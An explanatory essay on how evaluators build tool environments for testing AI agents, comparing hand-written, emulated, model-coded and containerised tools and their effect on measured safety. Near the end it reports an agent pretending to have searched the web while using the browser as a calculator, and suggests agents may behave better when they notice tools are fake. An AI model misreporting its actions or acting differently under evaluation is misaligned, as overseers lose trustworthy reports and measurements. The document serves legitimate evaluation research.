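Writing tools by hand takes a lot of work, and the code covers only the calls its programmer expected. It also tends to work perfectly, unlike real services. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems without using an emulator during the test, either by having a language model write the tools' code beforehand or by running real software on an isolated system.

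### Labour and coverage

The rent test needs only a few tools, but a company's support desk may use hundreds. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a test with 281 tools from a production catalogue. If each took a programmer half a day to write, the whole set would take about 140 working days, not counting the data behind the tools. The live versions were also unsuitable because they limit requests, could change real customers' records and often have no separate test environment. Fixed replies wouldn't have worked either, because the right reply depends on the customer's situation and what has already happened. The researchers therefore had a language model emulate the tools.

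Each tool also takes more work as the set grows, because the tools share state. If a payment lowers the balance, the balance lookup, the statement and any overdraft warning must all show it. Someone also has to find and fix the mistakes. The institutes in the nine-language test repaired some of their faulty tools after trial runs, but not all.

*Gecko* describes hand-written tools such as those in *τ-bench* as precise for the uses their designers planned, but hard to extend to others. Suppose an agent in the rent test searches by postcode:

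`find_payee(postcode="AB1 2CD")`

If the programmer planned only for searches by name, the code may return "invalid request" for any other search. A real bank might carry out the search or explain that it accepts only names, so the agent would know what to try next. With the generic error, the agent may give up on a task it could have completed at the real bank. Evaluators can collect unexpected calls in trial runs and write proper replies to them, but the next agent may make different calls.

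### Tools that never break down

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents depend on clean conditions. They took 199 single requests from five existing tests of tool calls and altered them in 22 ways. Each alteration imitates a problem reported by developers or documented in earlier research. The table shows the average fall in accuracy for 21 models, in percentage points.

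| What changes | Kinds of change | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or the tool descriptions | 4 | The user makes a typing error | 3 |
| The list of available tools | 6 | A second tool has the same name but the wrong arguments | 15 |
| Tools' names and their advertised cost or speed | 6 | A tool's name ends in "Budget", but its description gives a higher cost | 41 |
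| The reply to the first call | 6 | The call times out | 29 |

Only the last group changes what the tools return. The other 16 kinds of change affect text the agent reads before it calls a tool, so an evaluator with hand-written tools could make them by editing the request or the schemas.

The six faulty replies are a timeout, a limit on requests, a refused login, a server error, garbled data and a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The agent passes if it then makes the correct call. OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B both had an accuracy of 70.9% without faults, but with these faults o4-mini fell to 43.3% and Qwen3.5-9B to 29.2%.

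Zhou and colleagues make these faults deterministic by always returning the error on the first call, so every model encounters it at the same point. Evaluators can do the same with hand-written tools, but they have to think of each fault and program it. Emulation has a similar problem, since emulators rarely produce error messages unless the evaluator asks for them.

The scoring gives zero to some responses that may be right, such as telling the user that a service has refused a login. In 47% of one small model's failures after an error, the model replied without making another tool call, and in many of these replies it suggested trying again later. Some of the 29-point fall may therefore reflect reasonable behaviour.

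The models are also small or old. All except o4-mini have at most 32 billion parameters. Size didn't reliably help among these, as Qwen3-32B lost 38 points after a faulty reply and Qwen3-8B lost 29. Today's leading agents may recover much more often, especially in longer tasks where they can retry several times.

### Code written by a model before the test

A language model can take over much of the programming by writing the tools' code before the test, which people or programs then check. Wang and colleagues did this for the personal applications in *MCP-Persona* in five steps:

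1. People set up test accounts on 12 servers that connect agents to applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace application with chat and calendars.
2. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the real service. A model then produced more calls, including deliberately faulty ones. A second model checked that each faulty call had received a proper error message, as opposed to causing some unrelated breakdown.
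3. People worked out how each application organises its data. In Lark, for example, a user has calendars and a calendar has events. Software filled this structure with data, using real public posts where possible and replacing phone numbers with invented ones.
4. A model wrote shared code for searching and changing the data. It then wrote a Python program for each tool, based on the tool's schema, the recorded calls and replies, and the shared code.
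5. During the test, only these programs run. If an agent adds an event to a calendar, the program checks that the calendar exists, saves the event and returns a reply in Lark's format.

Wang and colleagues say that the code-writing step needs no human intervention. People still did much of the remaining work, including reviewing all 173 tasks. The method saves programming, but it requires people to set up accounts and collect examples.

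They tested fidelity on 50 recorded calls to 14 Lark tools. Half of the calls had succeeded on the real service and half had failed. Before each call, they set the simulated Lark to the state the real one had been in, so that a missing user or calendar couldn't cause a mismatch. They compared their tools with a baseline that had only the documentation.

| | With recorded replies | Documentation only |
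|---|---|---|
| Calls accepted, out of 25 that Lark accepted | 23 | 12 |
| Calls rejected, out of 25 that Lark rejected | 24 | 17 |
| F1 score | 93.8 | 53.3 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a tool accepts faulty calls or rejects valid ones. The baseline accepted faulty calls and rejected more than half of the valid ones, often because of nonexistent restrictions. It also returned generic error messages instead of Lark's own codes.

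This shows that recordings are valuable, but not that code is better than emulation. An emulator with the same recordings might also have done well, as MirrorAPI did after training on real replies. The sample is also small. The code handled 47 of 50 calls correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. If the model had already seen any of the 50 calls when it wrote the code, this range would be too optimistic. Each call started from the correct state, so the test couldn't measure whether small errors build up over a long task.

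### Building environments without a real service

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all the work by inventing applications instead of copying them. They built 191 environments for training agents, with about 19 tools each on average. An evaluator could build a test the same way.

A model reads existing collections of tasks and works out what kind of application each task would need. It then plans the application's data, rules and tools, and writes a piece of code for each tool. Software joins the pieces into one Python file and discards files with invalid syntax.

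Two more models then test the environment. One is given the tools and the current data, but not the code. It makes valid calls and faulty ones, such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, the tool's reply and the changes in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues keep the environment if at least 85% of 100 calls pass.

An environment can meet this threshold and still have serious faults. If the 100 calls are spread evenly across 19 tools, each tool gets about five. Two tools could fail every time and the environment would still score about 89%. The testing model may also miss faults, or report faults that aren't there.

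For each environment, a model creates the starting data first and then a task based on it, so the task won't ask the agent to cancel an order that isn't in the data. A model also writes small programs that check the final state, and the agent's score is the share of these checks it passes. There are about 7,000 such scenarios.

Song and colleagues compare coded environments with real and emulated ones on how easy they are to expand, control and explain, and on how consistent and stable they are. They give coded environments full marks on all five properties, but the comparison doesn't include fidelity. An agent's score in a coded environment may show how well it handles unfamiliar software, but not how it would do in Slack or at a particular bank.

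The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar systems. AgentScaler treats each tool call as a database read or write, and AutoForge creates harder tasks from the dependencies between tools. According to Song and colleagues, both need existing tools or documentation to start from, and neither checks the quality of its environments automatically.

### Where the mistakes go

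When a model writes code instead of outputs, its mistakes move into the code. Suppose the model writes this rule for the bank's payment tool:

`if balance > amount: make_payment()`

The symbol should be `>=`. If the account holds exactly £950, the tool refuses the £950 rent payment for every agent in every run. This biases the score, and more runs won't remove the bias. An emulator might make the same mistake in one run out of ten, which would add noise to the score.

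When a hand-written tool has a bug, a person can find the faulty line, correct it and be sure that every later run uses the right rule. With an emulator, the evaluator can only add an instruction, which the model may not follow. Running a tool's code is also more reliable than having a model predict its effects. In *EnvSimBench*, leading models often mispredicted how a call would change the state, even when they had the tool's code.

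Some mistakes are hard to find because the model makes them in more than one place. If it wrongly assumes that refunds go to a customer's gift card, it may write both a tool that sends the refund there and a check that passes only if the refund is there. An agent that correctly refunds the original payment card would fail the check. Comparing the tool with a real service can expose the error, but an invented shop has no real service to compare it with.

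Human testing is most useful for catching faults in the tool calls that a task is expected to need. For the search tasks in *MCP-Persona*, people ran the simulated tools to get the correct answers, so they would probably have noticed if one of those calls failed. Testers could miss a fault in a call that only one agent makes, and the fault could then lower that agent's score alone.

### Real tools in a container

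Evaluators can also run real programs in a container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a real command line, file system, Python interpreter and web browser. It also ran its own copies of three websites: OwnCloud for sharing files, GitLab for storing code and Plane for tracking work. If an agent publishes a confidential file on this copy of GitLab, the file really becomes public there, but nobody outside the container can see it.

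These tools did not have to be emulated, but the tasks still took a lot of work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, each with a program that checks the final state for harm. GPT-4o produced variations on them, and the researchers checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. The grading programs often needed several revisions, because agents found unsafe ways of acting that the first version missed. New tasks may also need new websites, which are hard to set up. Language models still simulate the agent's colleagues and customers, and they occasionally depart from their roles.

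Agents using real tools also sometimes fail before the test of their safety begins. According to the judge model, the agent never reached the risky step in 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the agent. For example, it might fail to log in or to download the file containing the trap. Such a run costs as much as any other but doesn't show how the agent would have handled the risk.

*LiveMCPBench* packages its tools in a container so that other researchers don't have to install them one by one. Only 1.3% of the server configurations considered at the start made it into the final set. Three students proposed 300 tasks, and three others checked them, which left 95. The container keeps the software the same, but not the news, prices or weather that the tools look up, so the test still relies on a judge model. The model's verdicts matched people's on only about 80% of runs.

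Containers don't guarantee repeatable outputs. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) describes a test that can repeat an agent's recorded calls to restore the state at each step, without running the agent again. Some of the test's real tools are nondeterministic, which makes these replays less reliable.

The approach also works only for software that an evaluator can install or safely connect to. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) covers 32 applications and 604 tools, with starting data based on realistic use. Wang and colleagues point out that it leaves out social media and workplace chat because these depend on personal accounts and permissions. Banking does too, so an evaluator who wants to run the rent test in a container still needs someone to write a simulated bank.

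### Do less realistic tools make agents look safer?

Li and colleagues argue that they do. Their main example is that agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks in *OpenAgentSafety*, which uses real tools, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu, which uses emulated ones. The tasks, agents and graders also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

The two figures also count different things. The 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent in a 2023 study. The 50% to 86% is the range for seven newer models on tasks where nobody means any harm, and it leaves out runs that ended before the risky step. Over all kinds of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of these models, with unsafe behaviour in 49.1% of the tasks where it reached the risky step. It failed to get that far in 39.7% of tasks. As a share of all tasks, its rate is:

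(1 − 0.397) × 49.1% = 29.6%

Counted this way, the gap between the safest agents in the two tests falls from about 25 points to about 6.

The grader can make a larger difference than that. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs from *OpenAgentSafety*, human reviewers rated 71.7% unsafe, while the judge model rated 35.9% unsafe. Both graded the same runs, so the tools did not cause the 36-point gap.

The review also contains a counterexample, Agent-SafetyBench. It has no real tools, but the 16 agents tested on it behaved safely only 30.4% of the time on average. The unsafe rate of about 70% is well within the range that Li and colleagues associate with more realistic settings.

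The review uses the phrase "security by incompetence" to explain the supposed effect, meaning that an agent looks safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm. But the phrase comes from WASP, the only test in the review that uses live systems. Real tools can make this problem worse, because an agent that can't log in can't leak a file. An emulator might let the agent log in and expose the unsafe behaviour.

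Simulation can also make a danger look greater than it is. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that simulated tests leave it unclear whether an attack would be practical in the real world. But simulation may understate a danger too. An agent may behave better if it notices that its tools are fake, and it can't mishandle a refused payment if the emulator never reports one. Whether simulation overstates or understates the danger probably depends on the task and the quality of the simulation.

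### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of how the tools are implemented, an evaluator would run the same agents on the same tasks with live, coded and emulated versions of each tool. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of design for a different question. It keeps the instructions and safety rules for a money transfer the same and changes only whether the model has access to tools.

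GitLab would suit the comparison because evaluators can run it in a container. They could make a coded copy from recorded calls, as Wang and colleagues did for Lark, and give an emulator the same starting data. The same graders should assess runs from all three versions without knowing which version produced each run. They would have to assess the agent's calls, because an ordinary emulator has no database to inspect afterwards.

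The results should also separate reaching the risky step from behaving unsafely there. Take an invented example:

| | Live tools | Emulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the risky step | 60% | 90% |
| Unsafe behaviour in those runs | 50% | 50% |
| Unsafe behaviour in all runs | 30% | 45% |

Once the agent reaches the risky step, it is equally unsafe with the emulator and on the real site. It looks worse with the emulator only if the evaluator counts all runs, because the emulator lets it past obstacles that stop it on the real site.

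An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% unsafe behaviour, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 350 independent runs of each agent with each version. Comparing results task by task could reduce this number, but repeating a small set of tasks many times would give less information than the same number of independent runs.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of all three versions. The test of MirrorAPI compared live and emulated tools, but it measured how often agents completed their tasks, not how safely they behaved. The closest evidence on safety is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used about 120,000 records of employees working with the coding agent Codex. The researchers cut each record off after a user's message and had a model continue from there, with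 an emulator supplying the tool outputs. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier sessions, several kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as with the real tools.

This is encouraging, but the emulator had much more than a tool description. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up the original session and other recorded calls, and had read-only access to network services. With these resources, a judge model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without them, the figure was 11.6%. The result therefore supports mixing real and emulated tools, and an emulator working from descriptions alone might not do as well.

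Williams and colleagues also found that an unrealistic setup made a model look much safer in one case. They resampled ordinary ChatGPT conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Before looking at data from the model's real use, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the real one, but they suspect the main cause was the software used to generate the replies, so even this case doesn't show what unrealistic tool outputs do on their own.
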